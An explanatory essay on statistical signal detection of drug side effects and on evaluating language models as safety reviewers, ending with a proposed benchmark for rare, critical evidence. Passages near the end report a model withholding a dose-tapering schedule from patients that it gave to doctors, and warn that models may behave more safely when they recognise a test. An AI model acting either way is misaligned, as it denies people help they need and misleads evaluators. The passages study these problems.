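Drug regulators routinely have to find rare but decision-critical evidence. The first sign of a dangerous side effect may be three or four reports in a database of millions, and regulators use statistics to judge whether such a cluster is a coincidence. These methods deliberately give a single report little weight, so regulators need other ways to catch the most serious reports. Language models can help with parts of this work, but in the most detailed test they agreed with experts least often when the evidence was weak.

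### Reports and signals

A clinical trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 6% chance of including a case of a side effect that occurs in one person in 50,000. Once a drug is on sale, regulators therefore rely partly on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers report harm they suspect a drug has caused. *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data* (Norén, 2005) notes that these reports also cover people whom trials usually exclude, such as children and pregnant women, and harms that appear only after long use.

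Side-effect reports are plentiful but unreliable. The FDA received more than two million in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026). Some reports describe a coincidence, or a symptom of the disease the drug was treating. Many real side effects go unreported, while news coverage of a suspected one can sharply increase reporting. The database also doesn't record how many people took the drug without harm, so *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that an analysis of reports can't measure the risk of a side effect or prove that the drug caused it.

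A signal is a reason to investigate, not proof of harm. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the narrower term "signal of disproportionate reporting" for a statistical result that no one has yet assessed clinically.

Even a large database has few or no reports on most combinations of drug and event. In 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) database held over 3 million reports, but its roughly 15,000 drugs and 2,000 reaction terms could form 30 million pairs. Norén reports that about 600,000 of those pairs had ever appeared in a report. Half of these had two reports or fewer, and only 15% had more than ten.

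### Comparing a drug with all the others

Suppose a database contains a million reports. A particular drug appears in 200 of them, a particular event in 100, and both in four.

| | Event reported | Event not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 96 | 999,704 | 999,800 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

If the drug and the event were unrelated, the expected number of reports naming both would be 200 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.02. The database has four, which is 200 times as many.

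Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, compared the share of a drug's reports that mention the event with the same share for other drugs. With a, b, c and d for the four inner cells, read from left to right and top to bottom, the proportional reporting ratio is:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Here it is 2% divided by 0.0096%, or about 208. The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead of shares:

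ROR = (a/b) / (c/d)

This comes to about 213. The two measures are nearly equal when the event makes up a small share of the reports. *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* notes that the British regulator uses the PRR and the Dutch monitoring centre uses the ROR.

Neither figure means the drug makes the event 200 times as likely. If doctors hear about a suspected link and report it more diligently, both ratios rise even though the risk hasn't changed.

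Evans and colleagues counted a drug-reaction combination as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. (Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance alone would produce.) They applied these thresholds to 15 new drugs in the British database and found 481 signals between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80, needed further investigation. The known side effects are evidence that the method detects real reactions, but the percentages don't show how many real reactions it missed.

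Some signals come from the disease being treated rather than the drug. Reports about a cancer drug, for instance, often mention symptoms of cancer. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* describes a pilot study that compared each of four drugs with others in the same therapeutic area instead of with the whole database. This should remove many false signals, but it could hide a side effect that all the drugs in that area share.

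### Why one report counts for so little

If the example had only one joint report instead of four, the PRR would still be about 50 and chi-squared about 48. Both are far above the thresholds, so only the requirement of at least three reports would keep the combination off the list.

A confidence interval doesn't solve this problem. Gauffin (2025), in *Disproportionality Functions for Pharmacovigilance*, the manual for a software package, gives the 95% limits of the PRR as:

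PRR × e^(±1.96s), where s = √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)]

The interval runs from about 77 to 561 with four reports and from about 7 to 360 with one. The thresholds for the EU's database, which *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* also used, require a lower limit above 1. A single report easily meets that condition, so the thresholds also require at least three reports.

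Regulators use the minimum because they search so many pairs. When a pair's expected count is 0.02, the probability of at least one coincidental report is about 2%, and the probability of three or more is about 1.3 in a million. If all 30 million pairs in the WHO database had that expected count, chance alone would produce at least one report for about 594,000 of them but three or more for only about 39. Real expected counts vary enormously, so these figures aren't estimates for the actual database, but they show why coincidences that are unlikely for any one pair are common in a search of millions.

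The WHO database uses a measure that makes small counts less impressive without excluding them outright. Bate, Lindquist and Edwards (1998), in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, introduced the method behind it. In the version that Gauffin documents, with O for the observed number of joint reports and E for the expected number, the information component is:

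IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that the combination appears as often as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio. Adding 0.5 to both numbers pulls the ratio towards 1, and so pulls the IC towards 0. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The strength of the pull is easier to see when the fraction is written as an average of the raw ratio and 1:

(O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5) = w × (O/E) + (1 − w) × 1, where w = E/(E + 0.5)

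In the example, E is 0.02, so the raw ratio of 200 gets a weight of only 3.8% and shrinks to 8.7. If the same ratio came from 4,000 reports with 20 expected, it would get a weight of 97.6% and shrink only to 195. The more data there is, the less shrinkage changes the ratio.

The method also gives a lower bound for the IC. Gauffin calculates it from a gamma distribution, which describes the plausible values of the ratio after the reports have come in. An approximation in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* needs only a calculator:

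lower bound ≈ IC − 3.3/(O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2/(O + 0.5)^1.5

The next table shows how the example changes with the number of joint reports when the totals for the drug and the event stay the same. The lower bounds come from the gamma distribution.

| Joint reports | PRR | IC | Lower bound of IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 102 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 155 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 208 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

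If a regulator treats a lower bound above zero as a signal, one or two reports are not enough in this example and three are. (The manual says that the count must exceed three, but by its own formula three reports are enough when fewer than about 0.35 are expected.)

DuMouchel reached a similar solution for the US database. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) deals with a table of millions of cells, most of which contain a 0 or a 1. DuMouchel recommends empirical Bayes, which uses the whole table to estimate how much to shrink each ratio, instead of fixing an amount such as 0.5 in advance.

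The WHO's monitoring centre has found rare side effects despite using shrinkage. It has used the IC routinely since 1998, and *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) lists two signals that the method detected and later evidence confirmed. One linked topiramate, an epilepsy drug, to glaucoma, and the other linked a common class of antidepressants to withdrawal symptoms in newborns. These successes don't show how many dangers the method missed. Bate and colleagues presented the method as an aid to expert assessment.

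The choice of threshold is a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, as *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio* observes. Norén argues that a false alarm is usually the smaller error, because an expert can review and dismiss it, whereas a missed signal never reaches the expert. But experts have limited time, and each false alarm they investigate may keep them from a real problem.

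### How grave single reports get attention

None of the formulas includes severity, so a single report of a patient whose bone marrow has stopped making blood cells would have the same IC as a single report of an unusual rash if the expected counts were equal.

The EMA deals with this by keeping a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that are rare in the general population and often caused by drugs. Examples are aplastic anaemia (the bone marrow failure just described) and toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Reviewers look at reports of these events whether or not the counts reach a statistical threshold.

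It makes sense to treat them differently for two reasons. When drugs cause a large share of all cases of a condition, a new case in someone taking a drug is more suspicious from the start. Missing a real danger of this kind is also much worse relative to following a false lead. If it is 200 times as bad as spending an afternoon on a false lead, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real link exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. The list leaves out harms that nobody thought to include, so regulators still need the statistical search and the judgement of people who read the reports.

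Reading individual reports can also reveal evidence that counting them misses. Reviewers ask whether the event began after the patient took the drug, whether something else could explain it, and whether it went away when the patient stopped. The strongest evidence is usually a positive rechallenge, in which the event returns when the patient takes the drug again. The WHO and its monitoring centre in Uppsala publish a scale for judging causality, and its top category, "Certain", requires a positive rechallenge. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found one in only 6,228 of the 1,484,350 US cases from 2024, or 0.4%. The lack of a positive rechallenge is little reassurance that a drug is safe, because few doctors would knowingly repeat a drug that might have destroyed a patient's bone marrow.

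So one detailed report can be more informative than several that only name a drug and an event. Regulators need both methods because the statistical search would still rank the detailed report below the others.

### Duplicates and masking

Three reports are much weaker evidence if two of them describe the same patient, which can easily happen when a doctor and a manufacturer both report a case. Norén developed a method that scores how well two reports match and gives more weight to agreement on rare details, because two reports are unlikely to share an unusual drug by chance.

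The method can wrongly flag similar cases as duplicates. In Norwegian data, it flagged several reports from one dentist about the same drug and reaction, all with the same start date. The reports concerned different patients, but they all came from one dentist's suspicion, so they were less independent than reports from several dentists would have been.

A large group of reports about one drug can also hide a signal for another, because the other drugs in the database supply the standard of comparison. This is called masking. Suppose the database from the earlier example receives more reports of the same event, all about a different drug already known to cause it. The four reports about the first drug don't change, but they stand out less because the event is now more common among the other drugs' reports.

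| Added reports about the known drug | Expected joint reports for the first drug | PRR | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 208 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 3.94 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With 20,000 added reports, the formula predicts four joint reports, the same number observed, so the signal disappears. With 2,000, the signal is weaker but still present, so masking in this example requires a very large imbalance. An initially weak signal would disappear with fewer added reports.

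The usual correction is to remove the reports about the known drug and recalculate. *Systematic analysis of drug-associated myocarditis*, a study of inflammation of the heart muscle in the WHO database, repeated its analysis of selected drugs not previously linked to the condition, leaving out reports on drugs already known to be associated with it. In the table, removing the 20,000 reports would restore the PRR of 208. The correction also discards cases in which a patient took both drugs. The known drug may be the real cause in some of those cases, but others may be evidence about the new one.

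Regulators can't correct for every factor at once. Norén calculated that separating reports by sex, age group, country and quarter of the year would create 324,000 groups, only about 30,000 of which contained any reports. Norén suggests searching with little or no adjustment and then examining the combinations that stand out. This removes false signals efficiently but can't recover masked ones, because a masked combination doesn't stand out in the first search.

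### Language models as reviewers

Language models could help most with the reading, which takes experts a lot of time. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026. The models did best on narrow tasks, such as finding the names of side effects in a doctor's notes, and less well at judging whether a drug had caused an adverse event.

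In the seven studies of drug interactions and safety signals, the models often caught most of the real problems but raised many false alarms. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude frequently reported drug interactions that were not in the reference standard. This error is the opposite of neglecting rare dangers, and it may be tolerable in a first search, but it adds work for the experts the models are supposed to help. Most of the 83 studies used past cases or benchmarks, so they offer little evidence about how the models would perform in a regulator's daily work.

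Ha and colleagues directly tested how well language models judge whether a drug caused an event. Three experts reviewed 55 US cases, each involving two to 11 drugs, and rated the link between each drug and the event on the WHO scale, producing 337 judgements. The initial sample contained no "Certain" pairs, so the researchers added five cases that each had at least one. They ran four models five times on every pair. The table shows the results for the most accurate combination of model and prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoning step by step and choosing its most consistent answer.

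| Experts' category | Pairs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92.0% | 69.7% |
| Probable or likely | 87 | 79.1% | 79.6% |
| Possible | 39 | 27.7% | 31.0% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 90.5% | 89.1% |

(The experts considered the one remaining pair impossible to assess.)

The model recognised "Certain" pairs, the rarest of these four categories, most reliably, identifying them in 23 of 25 attempts. Rarity alone evidently didn't make it overlook them. But there were only five such pairs, and each case included a clearly labelled record of what happened when the patient took the drug again, which makes the category easier to recognise.

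The model's precision would probably be lower in ordinary use. Over the five runs, it wrongly chose "Certain" ten times, or in about 0.6% of its judgements on pairs that were not "Certain". "Certain" pairs made up 1.5% of the test. If they made up 0.4%, the share of US cases with a positive rechallenge, the same error rates would reduce precision from 70% to about 38%. This estimate is rough, because the false alarms may have come mostly from the cases that the researchers added.

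The "Possible" category is more relevant to weak signals. It covers links that are plausible but have another reasonable explanation, and early evidence of a new side effect often fits that description. The model downgraded 40.5% of these judgements to "Unlikely" and upgraded 31.8% to "Probable". A system that sent only the more convincing cases to an expert would miss many of the downgraded ones. Ha and colleagues recommend that experts carefully review every case the model calls "Possible", but that review would also miss cases the model had wrongly downgraded to "Unlikely". Human experts find the category difficult too, so some of the errors reflect its vague boundary rather than a weakness specific to the model.

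Models do better when they only have to name the most likely suspect drug. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 50 reports. On the 45 reports that experts could assess, the models named a drug the experts had chosen 87 to 92% of the time, compared with 87% for pharmacy students and 78% for the labels already in the database. The experts had accepted two or more drugs in 28 of the 45 reports, which made a correct answer easier. The experiment comes from the same research group as Ha and colleagues' experiment and seems to use mostly the same reports, so the two are not independent evidence.

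A larger test shows how a model can make weak evidence look stronger. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to assess 723 reports with the Naranjo scale, which adds up points from ten questions. One question asks whether the event began after the patient took the drug. Experts gave no points for this in 99% of cases because the dates were missing. The model often gave two points anyway, inferring from the rest of the report that the timing was plausible. It made the opposite error on a question about objective evidence, such as a test result, giving no point in 247 cases where the experts gave one.

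Overall, the model chose the same final category as the experts in 45% of cases. Heckmann and colleagues raised this to 72% by adjusting the randomness of the model's output separately for each case. However, the score guiding the adjustment used the experts' answers, which wouldn't exist for a new report. The gain therefore shows that the model could produce better answers, but not that a regulator could obtain them.

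Lopez and colleagues divided the work among four agents, which searched the literature, checked the drug label, looked for objective evidence and assessed the case. A junior human assessor then read the agents' output and assigned the scores, which reached 79.4% agreement with the experts on 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports. This figure therefore measures how well a person works with the system, not how well the system works alone.

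### Applying these methods to model answers

Expected counts are useful for judging a model's answers because a warning that appears in every answer gives no information about a particular drug. Suppose a model mentions liver damage in 60% of its answers about a drug that causes it. If the model also mentions liver damage in 60% of its answers about drugs that don't cause it, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and the warning is boilerplate. If the second rate is only 6%, the ratio is 10. This comparison would expose generic caveats like those Cherla and colleagues found in answers about cancer drugs.

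A severity list would correct a different weakness, which is that tests such as Seah and colleagues' give trivial and grave omissions equal weight. Experts could choose the gravest items before a test begins, so that a model can't make up for missing them by listing many minor ones.

Shrinkage can keep an evaluator from drawing strong conclusions from a handful of questions. If a model misses two out of two warnings about a rare condition, its raw miss rate is 100%. Suppose it misses 20% of warnings in general, and the evaluator gives that average the weight of five questions. The estimate for the rare condition is then (2 + 1)/(2 + 5), or 43%, which is a reason to ask more questions. The evaluator should shrink only the estimate of the model's performance, because shrinking the warning itself would give patients less information about the conditions with the least data.

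The formulas for uncertainty transfer less easily because they treat each report as a separate observation. Ten reports usually describe ten patients, but repeated answers from one model all come from the same source. In the experiment by Ha and colleagues, the best-performing setup's answers agreed across five runs more closely than the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.915 against 0.762, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet it was still wrong about most "Possible" cases. An evaluator who collected a thousand such answers could measure the model's tendencies very precisely without learning anything more about the drug. The same caution applies when documents in a prompt repeat one another.

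## How sensitivity to rare, important evidence could be measured

A test of sensitivity to rare, important evidence has to compare rare facts with equally important common ones, then check whether the model's advice changes in response to rare facts that matter but not to those that don't. Researchers have already built most of the parts, such as counts of how often facts appear in text, severity grades, and pairs of cases that differ in one decisive finding. Apparently nobody has combined them, so the combined design here is a proposal, illustrated with invented results.

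### What an average conceals

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of which depend on a rare danger. A model that gets only those 20 wrong scores 98%, the same as a model whose only errors are 20 harmless dates in other answers.

Real models with similar error rates can also differ in how serious their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 open models and graded the severity of each error. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had nearly the same error rate but clearly different distributions of severity. The grades cover false statements, such as an invented court ruling, so they don't show whether models also differ in how serious their omissions are.

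A plain recall rate also gives every missing item the same weight. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which models covered most of the low-stakes items, such as administrative ones, but often left out emergency referrals and warnings about contraindicated treatments. It recommends capping the score of any answer that omits a safety-critical item, so that covering routine items can't make up for the omission.

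Another remedy is to look only at the worst results. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm, does this with a statistic from finance that averages the worst 5% of outcomes. This would show that a model sometimes fails badly, but not whether the failures involve facts that are rare in text.

### Crossing frequency with severity

The proposed test sorts facts into four groups by severity and by how often they appear in text. Comparing common and rare facts of the same severity shows how much frequency matters. Otherwise, a tester can't tell whether a model mentions a side effect because it is serious or because thousands of pages discuss it.

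Each subject should supply a fact to every group. For ciprofloxacin, the severe facts might be tendon rupture and the worsening of myasthenia gravis, and the mild ones nausea and a change in taste. A count would have to confirm that tendon rupture and nausea are each the more common of their pair in text. Because all four facts concern the same drug, how well known the drug is can't explain a difference between them. Rayeed and colleagues already held the drug fixed when they compared uses with contraindications. They suggest extending their search to clinical guidelines, full research articles and drug interactions.

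The groups should also match in how often the side effects occur in patients and how complicated they are to describe. Matching leaves much less data to compare. Jiang and colleagues formed only 13 matched pairs from 372 diseases of documented prevalence, too few to detect a gap smaller than about 12 percentage points.

Every item must also belong in the answer, which is easiest to ensure by asking for a full list of side effects.

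### A hypothetical result

Suppose testers ask a model for full lists and check for 50 items in each group.

| Hypothetical model | Common in text | Rare in text | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe items | 45 of 50 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 points |
| Mild items | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 points |

The frequency penalty is the recall rate for common items minus the recall rate for rare ones. This penalty is 10 percentage points smaller for severe items, so severity offsets a little of it. The model still omits 20 of the 50 severe dangers that people seldom write about.

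However, the offset depends on the scale. It disappears when measured in odds, because rarity divides the odds that an item appears by six for both severe items (from 9 to 1.5) and mild ones (from 4 to 0.67). Rarity increases omissions proportionally more for severe items, where they quadruple from 5 to 20, than for mild ones, where they triple from 10 to 30. Testers should choose the scale in advance. Percentage points are probably the most useful, because they correspond directly to the share of warnings that patients don't get.

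The 10-point offset could also be due to chance. If the items are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the severe penalty runs from about 14 to 46 points, so that penalty is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the offset runs from about −14 to 34 points, and it would take roughly 280 items per group for the interval around an offset of that size to exclude zero.

A second measure, severity-weighted omission, counts serious omissions more heavily:

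weighted omission = total weight of omitted items / total weight of all items

With NOHARM's weights of 24 for a severe item and 1 for a mild one, the hypothetical model has a weighted omission score of 25.6%. A second hypothetical model includes 45 common and 43 rare severe items, but only 30 common and 17 rare mild ones. Its weighted omission score is 13.6%, although both models include 135 of the 200 items (67.5% recall). The weighted score can't replace the table, because a model that omits common dangers and one that omits rare dangers could get the same score.

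### Testing each point of loss separately

Separate tests already exist for each of the five places where evidence can be lost, but they have mostly used different facts and models. The new step would be to run all five tests on the same items.

| Where the evidence drops out | Test | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| The model never encoded it | Stop a passage just before the fact and ask the model to continue | Tests on Wikipedia facts |
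| The model does not recall it | Ask a direct question without documents | Tests on Wikipedia facts |
| Other documents outweigh it | Put one document with the fact among several without it, then vary their number | Tests on disputed questions and invented records |
| The answer omits it | Ask an ordinary question and check the answer for the fact | Tests on side effects and specialist advice |
| The recommendation ignores it | Ask for a probability and a recommendation separately, with and without the fact | Partial tests on emergencies |

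The encoding and recall tests would take fairly little work to adapt. Calderon and colleagues generated their questions automatically from Wikipedia, and a manual check removed fewer than 2% of the remaining facts. The same process might work on drug labels. But a model that can't continue a label may still have encoded the fact from another source, so testers should try passages from several sources.

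Suppose the model in the example encoded 48 of the 50 severe items that are rare in text, recalled 40 of them on request, mentioned 30 in its ordinary answers and acted on 24. Of the 20 items missing from its answers, the model never encoded 2, could not recall 8 and left out 10 that it could recall. More training text would therefore do less good than a prompt or further tuning that made the model include what it can already recall. The model also mentions 6 dangers that its recommendations ignore. (The example assumes that an item never passes a later test after failing an earlier one. Real answers vary, so testers would have to repeat each question.)

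Results from the test with documents need to be counted separately because the prompt supplies the fact. A model that never encoded a warning might still use it well when a document states it.

### Whether the critical item changes the recommendation

To see whether a model acts on a critical piece of evidence, a tester can write two versions of each case, one with the evidence and one without it, and keep everything else the same. The tester can then measure how often the model's recommendation changes in the right direction.

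Turk (2026) built such a measure in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* by making 12 kinds of edit to the records of 224 cancer cases. One edit changed a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, after which a model should stop recommending drugs that target the HER2 protein. Before running any model, Turk specified how each edit should change the advice. An answer earned 1 point for making that change, half a point for acknowledging the new fact without fully changing the advice, and nothing otherwise.

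Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI averaged between 0.31 and 0.47 on sensitivity. They ranked very differently on coverage, a standard score for how much of the experts' advice an answer includes. Grok 4.20 ranked first on sensitivity but last on coverage, while GPT-5 ranked fourth on sensitivity but first on coverage. With only six models, the overall reversal could easily be chance (p = 0.36), but the comparison is a reason to measure both.

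All six models scored below 0.18 when the edit changed whether the patient had undergone surgery. Medical professionals reviewed 49 of those edits and flagged 29 as medically incoherent. In some records, one passage had changed while others still implied the original facts, and a careful model might reasonably treat the inconsistency as a data-entry error. The scores stayed low when Turk counted only the coherent edits, so faulty editing doesn't fully explain them.

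Replacing a finding usually makes a clearer test than deleting it, because a missing finding could mean either that the patient lacks the symptom or that nobody recorded it. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses replacement to create 5,383 pairs of patient stories. The second story in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the decisive findings with ones that point to another disease. The main measure is how often a model repeats its first diagnosis for the second story, counting only pairs whose first story it diagnosed correctly.

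GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the first stories correctly. In those pairs, it repeated the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time and switched to the correct one about 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis in 60.9% of its pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0%. GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding in more than 35% of its errors, so many failures happened before the model weighed the evidence.

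These rates may overstate the problem, because most of each second story still fits the original disease. Physicians judged 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs valid, but three of the tested language models had filtered the pairs. The stories cover only 49 fairly common conditions. The proposed test would sort the decisive findings by how often they appear in text, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Turk did.

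The tester also has to state how serious each kind of error is relative to the other, since this helps determine whether a finding is decision-critical. If the prompt leaves this out, a model that doesn't change its advice may just be weighing the errors differently from the tester. Testers can estimate the weighting the model uses.

### Rare items that should not matter

A model that changes its advice whenever any detail changes would do well on a test that contained only critical details. The test therefore also needs a control, an equally rare detail that should not change the recommendation, such as an unusual but harmless blood type.

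The control is necessary because added text can change the outcome even when it contains no new relevant evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), adding repeated, irrelevant or reworded text to a medical case changed the outcome 8.3% to 31.7% of the time when models worked alone. A system that managed the evidence for the same models reduced this to between 1.1% and 3.8%.

Clinicians should check that the control is irrelevant to the decision. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), researchers rewrote messages to change the patient's gender or tone. The clinicians' majority verdict changed in roughly 10 to 25% of the rewritten cases, which the researchers excluded. In the remaining cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain.

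A simple proposed measure of tail sensitivity is the critical result minus the control result. The models in the table are hypothetical.

| Model's behaviour | Advice changes after a critical item | Advice changes after an irrelevant item | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds mainly to what matters | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Changes its advice very easily | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Sends everyone to hospital | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

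Models can also give different answers to identical prompts. Running the unchanged case several times shows how much of the apparent response is noise.

### Why false alarms have to count

A model that listed every known side effect for every drug would include all 50 items in all four groups. Its frequency penalty and weighted omission would both be zero, the best possible scores, but its answers would be useless to a patient.

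The test therefore needs decoys, which are plausible side effects that the drug doesn't have. Side effects of related drugs would work well, but they should match the real ones in severity and in how often they appear in text. The false-alarm rate is the share of decoys that appear in the answers, and it would be 100% for the model that lists everything. Free-written answers can also contain invented risks that aren't on the decoy list, so testers should report precision as well. For recommendations, the equivalent of the false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies for which a model recommends hospital. Yamin and colleagues report this alongside the share of emergencies for which it does so.

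Combining omissions and false alarms into a single penalty can favor a model that lists everything. Suppose the first hypothetical model omits 25 severe items and includes 20 of 200 decoys. If an omission is R times as bad as a false alarm, the model's penalty is 25R + 20, while the penalty for listing everything is 200. Listing everything therefore has the lower penalty when R exceeds 7.2. This calculation treats each extra false alarm as equally harmful, but in practice a reader is more likely to miss the important item as the list grows. Reporting separate rates for omissions and false alarms avoids this problem.

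### Risk-sensitive scores published in 2026

Several recent evaluations weight errors by risk, but they measure different things. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scores medical answers by searching for risky language, such as instructions to change a dose, contraindications and advice to go to the emergency room:

score = total weight of the risky phrases found / (1 + log(1 + answer length))

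Doshi gave 200 invented patient questions to three versions of FLAN-T5, an old family of small models. The largest used urgent language in 33.5% of its answers and the smallest in 0.5%. Doshi acknowledges that the risk score doesn't check whether the advice is correct, so it can't show which model did better. If a patient with chest tightness needs an ambulance, an answer that says so gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't, so a model could lower its score by leaving out the warning. The score can still flag answers for an expert to check.

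*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates a model's potential harm across a whole population by combining failure rates with severity, the prevalence of a problem and the likely number of users. In its example about suicide attempts by US adolescents, the estimated harm is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6-Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of that difference can come from how many people use each product, so the estimate helps set priorities but doesn't measure how a model treats evidence. Weighting by prevalence also makes dangers that are rare in the world count for less.

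*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is the closest existing measure of harmful omission. It grades harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4 and harm from wrong statements on a scale of 0 to 3, then weights the omission grade by the scenario's urgency. Gringras, a physician, wrote the 60 scenarios. Good advice conflicts with a model's likely caution in all but six, which are controls where caution is correct.

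In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply of an anti-anxiety drug and can't get an appointment for six weeks. Claude Opus warned the patient about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but in all five answers it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, the model gave a schedule every time, so it evidently had the information and withheld it from the patient. That may have been defensible, since even the reference answer says that ten days is too short to come off the drug safely.

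Across the models, answers to patients were 13.1 percentage points less likely than answers to doctors to include essential actions that conflict with safety training. There was no clear difference for other essential actions. This is some evidence that later training, not missing knowledge, causes such omissions. But the two versions of each question also differed in wording and detail. Gringras also found no link between how much safety training a model had received and the size of the gap, though a comparison of only five models had little chance of finding one.

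### Estimating frequency when the training data are secret

If a model's training text is public, testers can count how often a fact appears in it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does this by counting the sentences that mention both of the things the fact connects. But this count can include sentences that state a different fact, since a sentence that names a drug and a disease may say either that the drug treats the disease or that it makes the disease worse.

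For closed models, some researchers use the frequency of individual words in public text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) does this for country names, and *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses the rarest word in a passage to estimate how much a model knows about the topic. Word counts would work badly in the proposed test because every fact about ciprofloxacin includes the same drug name, and "myasthenia gravis" may be common in medical text even if it seldom appears beside that drug.

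A better substitute is to count how often the drug and the side effect appear together in several large public collections, then keep only the facts that are clearly rare in all of them or clearly common in all of them. If the penalty for rare facts also appears in an open model, where exact counts are possible, a similar result from a closed model is more credible.

### Disagreements about severity

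Even trained staff disagree about how serious an event is. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* asked nurses to grade several hospital errors. For an allergic reaction to contrast dye, 131 nurses chose moderate harm and 115 chose severe harm. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose moderate harm and 103 chose "sentinel event", the label for the most serious errors.

The nurses may have imagined different consequences, since a mislabelled specimen can cause a short delay or the wrong operation. Graders should therefore judge a specific omission for a specific patient. Testers could restrict the severe group to items that all graders call severe, as NOHARM does. They could also repeat the analysis with other weights. If small changes in the weights alter the ranking of models, the test can't support a claim about which model is safer.

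### Graders that overlook the same evidence

A large test needs automated graders, but a language model used as a grader may neglect the same rare facts as the model it grades. Lin, Welch and colleagues found reason for concern when they asked a language model to identify important omissions from hospital summaries. Two clinicians both confirmed only 17 of its 250 candidates, about a quarter as many as they confirmed for a specially trained model.

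In *IatroBench*, one automated judge found no omission harm in 477 (86.6%) of the 551 answers where a more detailed evaluation had found some. But physicians who used the judge's instructions agreed with it about as closely as they agreed with each other, or more closely. Gringras traces the failure to the instructions, which called for a low harm score for any refusal that referred the user to usable help. A better grader following them would have made the same mistake. The detailed evaluation isn't neutral, because Claude Opus carried it out and Claude was among the models tested.

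*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) replaces the single judge with a jury of language models. A jury can correct mistakes that its members make independently, but not an oversight that they share. The proposed test would lower this risk by giving the grader the exact fact to look for, so it doesn't have to decide what is important. Experts should also check a sample of answers from each of the four groups. If the grader overlooks rare items in the answers more often than common ones, the results will show a frequency penalty that the tested model doesn't have.

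### Models that recognise a test

A model might be more careful when it recognises that it is being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that test results can then overstate how safely a model behaves in ordinary use. Tests of sensitivity to rare, important evidence may be especially vulnerable to this problem, because a tidy case with one strange and alarming detail looks like a test question.

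Testers can give a model the same facts as an exam question and as an ordinary, slightly untidy message, then compare what it omits in each case. They can also hide the critical cases among many routine ones, which lets them measure false alarms when critical cases are about as rare as they are in practice. Neither step proves that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

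If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons whose operations had so far produced no complications. The limit is the error rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

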